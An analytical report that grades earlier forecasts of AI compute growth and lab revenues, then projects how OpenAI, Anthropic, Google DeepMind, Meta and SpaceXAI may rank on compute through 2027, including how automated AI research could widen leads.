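Vague claims get no credit, even if they sound right later. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), the investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI, dismisses Anthropic's lead in sales as short-term and says that OpenAI's investment in compute gives it "a fundamental cost advantage". He prefers to compare the companies by the tokens they sell, but he gives no figure and no date before 2030.

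Even careful scorers end up with many unclear cases. The State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own predictions every year, recorded two hits, three misses and five "partials" for the previous year.

### How AI 2027 forecast the growth of compute

AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025, offers the most numbers to check. Dean projected that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and that the two or three largest developers would each use 15 to 20% of it. He built the total from the supply of chips:

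1. Chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation per unit of silicon each year. Dean took this rate from Epoch AI's historical data and checked it against Nvidia's plans for its Rubin chips.
2. Manufacturers increase the total area of AI chips they make about 1.65-fold a year. Dean expected two bottlenecks, in high-bandwidth memory and in the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. He thought capacity for both would double yearly, but he divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.
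3. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

Dean then estimated what share of the chips each company would own, partly from announced budgets, and what share each developer would use. He expected the leading developer's share of world compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year. Its compute would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year, or 40-fold in the three years to December 2027. Dean named OpenAI as the leader only for illustration, so this report doesn't score that choice.

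Dean forecast a world total of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running. Dean's forecast was very close, but partly because two errors cancelled out. He started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and projected 2.1-fold growth in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled that year, which implies a starting point of only about 6.7 million.

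Dean's figure of 100 million by the end of 2027 requires the total to grow 2.2-fold a year from 20 million. Epoch AI suggested that planned spending for 2026 would buy two- to threefold growth, so his figure looks reachable and possibly too low. Spending has run well ahead of his projections of $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, though its figure and Dean's may not cover exactly the same things.

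The forecast for the leader is also on pace. Dean predicted that it would use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 0.9 million if it grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates. The fleet grew 4.5-fold that year, so it needs to grow only threefold in both 2026 and 2027 to complete the 40-fold increase. The rough estimates of 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e for December 2026 would meet the growth needed in 2026.

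### Where the forecast did worse

Dean gave each developer's share of world compute for the ends of 2024 and 2027. Assuming a steady rate of increase between those dates gives a rough figure for the end of 2025 to compare with Epoch AI's estimates. Each range below shows a developer's compute as a share of all the chips sold (lower end) and of those probably running (upper end).

| Developer | AI 2027, end of 2024 | Steady path, end of 2025 | From Epoch AI's estimates, end of 2025 | AI 2027, end of 2027 |
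|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 8% | 9–11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 8% | 8–10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6% | 6–7% | 11% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4% | 5% | 5–6% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 4% | 3–4% | 12% |

All five developers are close to the path, and Meta has already reached its share for 2027. Only OpenAI and Google reach 15% in Dean's figures for 2027, so his summary should say "two" developers, not "two or three".

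The table makes the forecast for SpaceXAI look better than it was. Dean separately projected that xAI, as it was then called, would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 to the 200,000 it had. Epoch AI estimates that it had 615,000 in total in December 2025, less than half of what Dean projected. He had relied on an announcement that xAI would spend around $30 billion on servers that year. His projections for the chips that Google and Meta would own were much closer, about 20% too low for Google and 17% too high for Meta. SpaceX has since rented out a large part of its capacity to competitors. If the lab has 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e in December 2026, its share of the world total will probably be below 5%, and a 12% share a year later looks very unlikely.

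**China's share** depends on which chips are counted. Dean expected it to stay at around 12%, though he gives 13% or 14% in some places. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers only chips that Chinese companies own and excludes smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled compute at 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the chips sold worldwide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has the broadest count, which includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad through the cloud. It estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

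The broad count suits Dean's forecast because he included compute that China uses in Malaysia and Singapore. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 14% of the 20 million sold, with a range of 9 to 24%, so the forecast is on pace, but the evidence is weak. Dean was also right that China would make more of its own chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. He expected China to put 90% of its compute into a unified national effort to build advanced AI by the end of 2027, but in 2026 its developers were still releasing competing models.

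The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the forecast pace, but that compute growth was mostly on pace. The 65% figure averages the results by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead, seven of which were about compute, gives 75%. The group preferred the lower figure because it considers compute less informative about the pace of AI progress than direct measures of what models can do.

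They made one exception, for the largest single training run. Dean had expected a run of 10^27 operations by May 2025 and one four times larger by February 2026. In early 2026, their best guess was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that Grok 4 used 5×10^26 operations, half of what Dean had expected by May 2025.

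Dean may have been right about total compute and wrong about the largest run because he misjudged how developers divide their chips. He assumed that OpenAI spent 40% of its compute on training runs in 2024 and only 4% on research experiments, but Epoch AI found that final runs took the smaller part of OpenAI's research compute. Dean labelled this part of the forecast "exploratory and uncertain".

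AI 2027 also forecast the lead itself, putting its fictional top company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025. The authors later estimated that the real lead among the top US companies was zero to two months. A reader objected that they hadn't said which company was in front, and that different companies led in different areas. Both points make the new figure hard to check, but the original was clearly too high. A gap of two months or less also fits the small differences in Epoch AI's capability scores.

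### Nesov's threshold for frontier training

Vladimir Nesov wrote in *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* that five companies had enough compute to train frontier models and were trying to build human-level AI. He expected this to remain true in 2026 for Google and OpenAI, and "plausibly also" for Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Nesov did give a threshold, which makes part of the claim testable. For 2026 it was a training system with 400,000 Nvidia chips in linked racks of 72, the size planned for OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas. Such a system would need 1 GW of power, cost $35 billion to $45 billion, and do as much arithmetic as about 1 million H100s. He accepted that several campuses could count as one system if the connections between them were fast enough.

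Google and OpenAI very probably passed. Both already had over 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet has probably more than tripled since, so the company could use half its chips for other work and still have enough. But neither company has confirmed a single training system of that size, and outsiders don't know how many of Abilene's chips were running in 2026.

The second half of the claim can't be scored, since "plausibly" allows either result. Anthropic, with perhaps 4 to 5 million H100e in December 2026, seems to have enough compute in total. SpaceXAI is borderline, because its estimated range includes the threshold and it would have to use nearly all of its chips for training. Nesov's reasons are easier to judge. He thought financing would become harder and wasn't sure that Amazon and Anthropic had started building in time, but Anthropic found the money and could rent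 chips that were already running.

Nesov also wrote that the compute barrier was "increasingly insurmountable" for any company without impressive achievements in AI. He gave no date or amount of compute that would prove this wrong, and any newcomer that succeeded could be said to have had impressive achievements. His closest testable claim is that he knew of no sixth company likely to have enough compute in 2026. No published estimate contradicts it, though Epoch AI notes that it knows little about the in-house AI efforts of Microsoft and Amazon, which might have a lot of compute.

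The cost of entry is high, but "insurmountable" is too strong. Renting 1 million H100e for a year costs about $18 billion at $2 an hour each, and $39 billion at the $4.50 that Google seems to pay SpaceX. A reader on Nesov's forum asked about Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had recently raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The $2 billion would rent such a fleet for about six weeks at the lower price. However, a start-up with a promising new method might persuade a cloud company to supply the chips, or a larger developer to buy the start-up.

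### When Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's

In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth curves to Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenue, starting when each reached $1 billion. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If both rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. After July 2025, however, Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year, and at that rate it would overtake OpenAI in December. Epoch AI warned that the interval covered only statistical noise in the data and that growth this fast often slows.

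The crossing came earlier. Muppidi reported in April that Anthropic had passed $30 billion, up from $19 billion about a month before, while OpenAI had topped $25 billion at the end of February. She thought Anthropic was probably ahead even allowing for some differences in accounting. That isn't certain for April, since OpenAI's estimate that its own accounting would cut Anthropic's revenue by a quarter puts Anthropic at $22.5 billion. Actual quarterly revenue gives a clearer answer:

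| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, less a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | about $17 billion | about $13 billion |

Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter on either method, so Epoch AI's forecast of a crossing by mid-2026 was right. The forecast was also more accurate than the companies' own plans, which budgeted for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 at OpenAI and fourfold at most at Anthropic. With OpenAI starting from about $20 billion and Anthropic from about $9 billion, those rates would have delayed the crossing until spring 2027. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter also thought Anthropic would be lucky to match OpenAI by the end of the year.

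OpenAI then seemed to recover. In late September, Hu and Singh reported that its annualized revenue had risen by more than 70% since the beginning of July, to nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*). Nine days later, Mills (2026) corrected the total to $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI had given investors the higher number to show what its revenue would be under Anthropic's accounting.

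The $70 billion figure is a misleading measure of OpenAI's growth but useful for comparing the two companies. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion for the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). By the same accounting, OpenAI's figure from a month earlier was only about 14% lower. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's better quarter to new models, price cuts and AI agents. It puts Anthropic's growth at 47%, almost the same as OpenAI's.

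The recovery didn't last through the autumn. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI was still at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Reuters said in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify the account.

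These figures matter for compute because developers use revenue to buy chips and attract loans, which sustains what You and Bye call the "compute feedback loop". When OpenAI's growth seemed to be speeding up in September, Oracle's shares rose 5.3%. An analyst quoted by Hu and Singh explained that OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog of compute orders, now looked more able to pay.

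OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, and Anthropic expects to incur about $452 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that comes to roughly $180 billion a year for OpenAI, more than three and a half times its current annualized revenue, and $110 billion a year for Anthropic, about one and a third times its revenue. OpenAI had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so a few slow months don't threaten its next data centres. But if its revenue stayed flat for a year or two, it would have to borrow much more, renegotiate contracts or build less.

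### FutureSearch's pick for the end of 2026

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* forecasts which company will have the best AI systems, "broadly construed", at the end of the year. FutureSearch is a forecasting company. The article is undated but probably comes from around January 2026, since it treats Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as the newest models. It ranks five companies on five factors, with 1 as the best:

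| Company | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automated research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but the author chose Anthropic and gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place", because talent and the use of AI to speed up a company's own research matter more than the other three factors. The author doesn't say how much more. If those two factors each get a weight of *w* and the others get 1, Anthropic's total is 11 + 2*w* and Google's is 4 + 6*w*. Lower totals are better, so Anthropic comes out ahead only if *w* is above 1.75.

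The pick looks good so far. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was at or near the top of both the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI. But the forecast isn't due until the end of December, and the author gave neither a probability nor a test that would settle it. If the two indexes disagree on 31 December, supporters and critics of the pick can both claim they were right.

FutureSearch's compute ranking was poor. Its correlation with Epoch AI's order for December 2025 is −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. FutureSearch ranked companies partly by what they owned and planned to build, so it favoured xAI for its planned expansion and marked down OpenAI and Anthropic for using other companies' chips. It thought the best those two could hope for was "to not fall further behind". A few months later, Anthropic, which FutureSearch had ranked last, rented an entire data centre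 from xAI's parent company.

FutureSearch did better in predicting that a compute shortage wouldn't slow Anthropic much. Despite the outages and usage limits, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew ninefold in the ten months to October.

### A platform forecast for 2028

Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems because they publish a question and a closing date, and combine many people's answers. Metaculus' *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025) concerns the share of compute capacity that the largest holder will have on 1 January 2028. In November 2025, the combined estimate of 85 forecasters was 25.4%.

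That is about the share Google already owned at the end of 2025, so the forecasters expected little change at the top. Dean forecast that Google's share of ownership would fall to 18%, level with Microsoft and Amazon, so at most one of the two forecasts can be close. Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five large US companies held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but that doesn't show whether the largest of the five gained share.

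The word "held" is also ambiguous, which could make the question hard for Metaculus to resolve. If it means owned, Google is the obvious candidate to rank first. If it means used, a company that rents its chips could rank first, and the figure is likely to be lower, since OpenAI used only about 9 to 11% at the end of 2025.

### Results so far

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

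| Claim | Made | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: world has 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 20 million sold, about 16 million running | Right |
| AI 2027: leader averages 1 million H100e in 2025 | April 2025 | About 0.9 million, if OpenAI is the leader | Right |
| AI 2027: xAI adds 1.3 million H100e in 2025 | April 2025 | About 0.6 million in total | Wrong |
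| AI 2027: training run of 10^27 operations by May 2025 | April 2025 | No known run of that size by then | Probably wrong |
| AI 2027: rivals are 3–9 months behind in late 2025 | April 2025 | 0–2 months, by the authors' own estimate | Wrong |
| AI 2027: leader's compute grows 40-fold by the end of 2027 | April 2025 | 4.5-fold in the first year | Not due, on pace |
| AI 2027: two or three developers have 15–20% each by the end of 2027 | April 2025 | OpenAI 9–11%, DeepMind 8–10% at the end of 2025 | Not due, on pace |
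| AI 2027: China stays near 12% | April 2025 | 10–14%, with smuggled chips and perhaps cloud use | Not due, on pace |
| Nesov: Google and OpenAI have frontier training compute in 2026 | June 2025 | Both have far more than the threshold in total | Very probably right |
| Nesov: Anthropic, Meta and xAI plausibly do too | June 2025 | Anthropic probably, xAI borderline | Can't be scored |
| Nesov: barrier "increasingly insurmountable" for newcomers | June 2025 | No sixth company known | Too vague |
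| Epoch AI: Anthropic's revenue passes OpenAI's by mid-2026 | Early 2026 | Passed in the second quarter | Right |
| FutureSearch: Anthropic last on compute, xAI second | About January 2026 | Anthropic third, xAI fifth at the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| FutureSearch: Anthropic has the best AI at the end of 2026 | About January 2026 | First or second on two indexes in November | Not due, no agreed test |
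| Metaculus: largest holder has 25.4% in January 2028 | November 2025 | Google owned about 25% at the end of 2025 | Not due |

The clearest repeated error is confusing the chips a company owns or announces with the chips it will use. This error led Dean and FutureSearch to expect far too much of xAI, and FutureSearch to underrate OpenAI and Anthropic.

Forecasters also tended to underestimate growth. Dean's forecast growth rate for world compute in 2025 was too low, and Anthropic grew faster than both its own plan and Epoch AI's extrapolation. Forecasters overestimated the gaps between the leading companies, too. AI 2027 predicted a lead of three to nine months, which was too long, and OpenAI made a related mistake in its memo by assuming that Anthropic would keep to its cautious plans.

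Forecasts of total compute have done better than forecasts of the size of the lead. But compute forecasts for individual companies had mixed results, and FutureSearch may well turn out to be right about the best developer even though it got the compute ranking badly wrong. Total compute is easier to predict over a year or two because chip factories expand slowly and buyers order far ahead. Which company will have the best model is harder to predict because one or two points often separate the leaders.

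The sample is too small to show that one kind of forecast is generally more reliable. Eight of the fifteen rows come from a single project, and their results are related, since a mistake about world compute affects every developer's share. FutureSearch describes itself as a co-author of AI 2027's timeline forecast, so its views aren't fully independent either. Epoch AI supplied one of Dean's main growth rates and most of the figures used to check his forecast, so an error in its data could make the forecast look better than it was. Dean also commented on a draft of Epoch AI's May 2026 article.

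## Projecting the ranking to the end of 2027

Outsiders can project how OpenAI and Anthropic will compare through the end of 2027 because rough versions of both companies' plans are public. They can do little more than guess about Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Three scenarios for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI told investors that its capacity would reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example of that range. Two people who know Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express in November that the company would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Both sets of figures probably leave out cooling, so they are roughly comparable.

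In one scenario, both companies meet these plans. In the others, either OpenAI reaches 12 GW six months late or Anthropic reaches 7 GW six months late. The table assumes that a late company grows at a steady rate from the end of 2026, when OpenAI has 5 GW and Anthropic 3.5 GW, until it reaches its target in mid-2028.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio | Lead time, power only | Lead time with better algorithms |
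|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 | 3 months | 1 month |
| End of 2027, both on time | 12 GW | 7 GW | 1.7 | 9 months | 2 months |
| End of 2027, OpenAI late | 9.0 GW | 7 GW | 1.3 | 4 months | 1 month |
| End of 2027, Anthropic late | 12 GW | 5.6 GW | 2.2 | 13 months | 3 months |

The 2027 lead times assume that Anthropic's power keeps doubling every year, compared with threefold growth for 2025. The last column also accounts for algorithmic progress, using Epoch AI's best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year.

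If both companies are on time, OpenAI's lead in power grows from about three months to nine. Less than half of that increase comes from the higher ratio. At threefold growth, a ratio of 1.7 would be a lead of only six months, and the other three months come from Anthropic's slower expansion. Better algorithms reduce the nine-month lead to two months, or about two and a half points on the ECI.

Delays could easily affect both companies, since they compete for the same turbines and electricians. If both are six months late, the ratio is 1.6, almost the same as if neither is. On these figures, OpenAI would have to be about a year and a half late for Anthropic to catch up. OpenAI's managers have discussed lowering their expectations for 2027, but nothing reported so far suggests a delay that long.

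The result is much closer if Anthropic reaches the 9.5 GW that the newsletter *Measured AI* projects and if that figure also excludes cooling. OpenAI's lead would then be 1.3 even if both companies were on time, and Anthropic would move ahead if OpenAI were a little over four months late. Whether the *Measured AI* figure includes cooling therefore affects the result about as much as a six-month delay.

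Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy another 5 GW of TPUs in 2027 and 10 GW more in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026). The 5 GW alone is hard to reconcile with the 3.5 GW that Anthropic's insiders expect it to add from all its suppliers. Broadcom may be including cooling, or it may be counting chips that it will ship in 2027 but that Anthropic will switch on later. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts he worries about this delay. He said "We can ship significantly more," but he did not know whether customers would put the chips to work on time.

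Anthropic has contracted for far more computing capacity than it is running. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that on 30 June the company had about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. According to Parekh's *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (2026), its new campus in Louisiana will provide 245 MW of usable power and should start in the second quarter of 2027. To add 3.5 GW in a year, Anthropic needs the equivalent of 14 such campuses. It buys cooling systems and other equipment itself to save time. The supplier Vertiv says its prefabricated units halve the usual installation time, but that doesn't help much at a site still waiting for its grid connection.

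The trend in spending suggests a different outcome. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic would catch up in 2027 or early 2028. But Anthropic's annualized spending would then rise from about $67 billion in December 2026 to $270 billion a year later. With capacity growing from 3.5 GW to 7 GW over the same period, its yearly cost per gigawatt would double from $19 billion to $38 billion. That is hard to believe even with chips scarce, so either Anthropic's spending will grow much more slowly in 2027 or the company will have well over 7 GW. OpenAI's trend fits its plan better, since its cost per gigawatt would rise only from about $17 billion to $21 billion.

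OpenAI's lead may shrink again after 2027. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) compares OpenAI's plan for 30 GW by 2030 with Anthropic's contracts. Reaching 30 GW from 12 GW at the end of 2027 requires growth of only 36% a year, which would give OpenAI about 16 GW at the end of 2028. *Measured AI* projects more than 15 GW for Anthropic that year, or about 11 GW excluding cooling. Both 2028 figures are too far off to rely on heavily, but they make it less likely that OpenAI's lead will keep widening indefinitely.

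### The other three developers

Epoch AI says it doesn't know enough about DeepMind's or Meta's compute to measure how fast either is growing. Without a growth rate, there is no sound way to project their capacity to 2027.

We can project DeepMind's compute only by assuming that Google's fleet grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year, like the world total, and that DeepMind keeps the same share of it. DeepMind would then have 10 to 14 million H100e at the end of 2027. OpenAI's 12 GW would come to about 14 million H100e at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, and Anthropic's 7 GW to about 8 million. DeepMind could therefore be anywhere from level with OpenAI to only slightly ahead of Anthropic. The projection would also change if Google gave DeepMind a larger share of its fleet or sold more of its TPUs to Anthropic.

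Meta's compute is even harder to project. Its AI lab may rent much more compute in 2027 than it did in 2025, and Reuters reports in *Broadcom hebt Prognose für KI-Umsatz deutlich an* that Broadcom also makes AI chips for Meta. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those chips Meta will use to choose advertisements instead of training models.

SpaceXAI's rank is easier to project because its sites are known. Suppose SpaceX ended every rental contract and gave its own lab all of Colossus 1, its smaller sites, and the roughly 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI reported in May as the target for Colossus 2. The lab would have about 1.8 million H100e, an eighth of what OpenAI plans. With Epoch AI's higher forecast for Colossus 2 in early 2027, the share would still be only about a seventh. Unless SpaceX opens a very large new site in 2027, its lab will probably stay in fifth place.

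### The limit set by world supply

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can grow faster than the chip industry only while there is compute left for them to take from other users. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two developers that start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples:

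share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles in about two and a half years (ln(2) ÷ ln(4/3)). If we count from the end of 2025, they would have 36% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and 40% in mid-2028.

The two companies' actual plans would use less than that. At the GB200's efficiency, their 19 GW is about 23 million H100e. If the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025 grow 2.5 to 3-fold a year, the total will reach 100 to 144 million by the end of 2027, and the two companies will have 16 to 23% of it. Newer chips would raise that share somewhat. Total world supply is therefore unlikely to stop either company from reaching its 2027 target, though a shortage of one part, such as memory, still could.

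The limit matters more after 2027. In its June newsletter, Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of about $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require investment to more than double annually from that level. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise, the leaders' compute growth would slow towards the industry's rate, and a given ratio between two leaders' compute would correspond to a lead of more months.

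Chip supply is still growing fast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because many were a newer, faster type, their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

Broadcom expects its growth to slow from doubling every quarter. It has secured enough wafers, memory and other parts to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and again to $230 billion in 2028. If each dollar keeps buying 30% more compute each year, the compute Broadcom ships would grow about 2.6-fold a year. Tan said demand for 2027 exceeds what Broadcom can supply.

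Demand from users may be growing faster still. Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. If the two were equal today, customers a year from now would want about three times as many tokens as the chips could produce. In practice, higher prices and usage limits would keep demand from exceeding supply by that much. Epoch AI also warns that direct comparisons are difficult, and its newer measure suggests a smaller gap, with capacity for AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year.

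### Whom scarcity favours

A shortage favours companies that already have chips or have contracts for them at old prices. Google is in the best position, since it owns the most AI compute and designs its own chip. It can give TPUs to DeepMind or sell them at a high price, although selling them to Anthropic strengthens one of DeepMind's main rivals. SpaceX benefits from renting out chips, but its own AI lab can't use the chips that SpaceX rents to others.

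When capacity comes up for sale, whoever can earn the most from it has the advantage. The energy analyst Hans Royal, whom Parekh cites, calculates the highest electricity price at which an AI data centre could still earn a return. In the third quarter of 2026, that price was $5,631 per megawatt-hour for commercial AI in general and $12,791 for the most advanced developers, while the wholesale price is typically about $50. A small developer will usually lose an auction to the most advanced ones.

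OpenAI has the larger fleet of the two leaders, but Anthropic can better afford high prices for compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute. OpenAI probably took in about 70 cents, if its spending was on course for the $50 billion it had planned for the year. Anthropic's figure is still almost $1.30 if its revenue is reduced by a quarter to allow for its accounting. If chips stay scarce through 2027, Anthropic may be able to outbid OpenAI for any capacity that becomes available, as it did with Colossus 1. Anthropic would lose this advantage if its revenue stopped growing, because most of its contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

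### When AI systems do the research

The strongest reason to expect leads to widen is that AI systems have begun to do AI research. Until recently, a company that wanted more researchers had to hire them, and there were few to hire. If AI agents can do the same work, developers can use compute for research labour as well as experiments. The developer with the most compute then makes the fastest progress and gets better agents, which speed up its research further. Anthropic's prospectus describes this as central to its business. Zvi reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

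Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that fits this case:

research speed = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, from people and AI agents together, and C is the compute available for experiments. The weight a sets how much labour matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the *elasticity of substitution*, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When the elasticity is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, but when it is low, they have to wait for results.

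Suppose that a is one half and AI agents increase a developer's research labour tenfold, with no extra compute for experiments:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed after a tenfold increase in labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 times | At most 2 times |

If labour and compute are poor substitutes, automating AI research gives each developer a one-time speedup, after which compute for experiments limits progress. Better agents then add little, so the feedback loop between better agents and faster research fades out.

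The developer with more compute still has an advantage. If two companies have the same number of researchers but one has 1.7 times as much compute, that company works about 1.3 times as fast while people do all the research, at any of the elasticities in the table. If agents do all the research and both companies use the same share of their compute to run them, the company with more compute has 1.7 times as much of both research labor and compute for research, so it works 1.7 times as fast, again at any of these elasticities. Automation therefore makes a compute lead more valuable, even if automation speeds up research only modestly. The elasticity starts to matter once the company with more compute also has better agents.

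OpenAI has published some evidence on how much its researchers value the two inputs. It asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answers, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, were 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad and the elasticity is 1, then

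0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a)

which gives a weight of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. Losing either amount would slow research by 19%, so the agents would be making it about 23% faster. These numbers are only as good as employees' guesses in a survey. They also can't show what the elasticity is, because that would require knowing how the answers change once labour becomes plentiful.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than 23%. OpenAI (2026) reported that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400. Epoch AI finds that spending has recently been doubling roughly every month. The agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in August and 5.7 in October.

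That pace can't last long. For 1,000 researchers, $2,400 a day comes to about $600 million over a working year, little more than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Six more monthly doublings would raise the annual cost to about $38 billion. List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, but within a year the agents would compete with experiments and paying customers for the same chips. A company with a larger fleet could postpone that choice, but at this rate twice the compute would delay it by only one month.

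The agents are also still unreliable. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. Researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. One was sure he could still judge better than an agent which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't sure this would stay true for long.

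OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks may hold research back, and that compute could become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). We would expect this if labour and compute were poor substitutes. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers had received both more compute and better agents, so we can't tell which of the two they had been short of.

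Model scores show at most a slight acceleration. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's own index. These rates cover different periods, and the difference between them is well within the uncertainty of such estimates. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first of its public models to reach that level.

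### What could shrink a lead

A follower benefits from much of what the leader pays for. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and followers can copy published or leaked ideas at little cost and distill released models. This is probably the main reason open-weight developers have stayed only about half a year behind the leaders with a small fraction of their compute.

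Followers can also buy the coding agents that the leader's own researchers use, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell theirs. Anyone with an account can run GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. OpenAI's agents can therefore give it a lasting advantage over Anthropic only if it keeps the best ones in-house for a long time or can afford to run many more of them.

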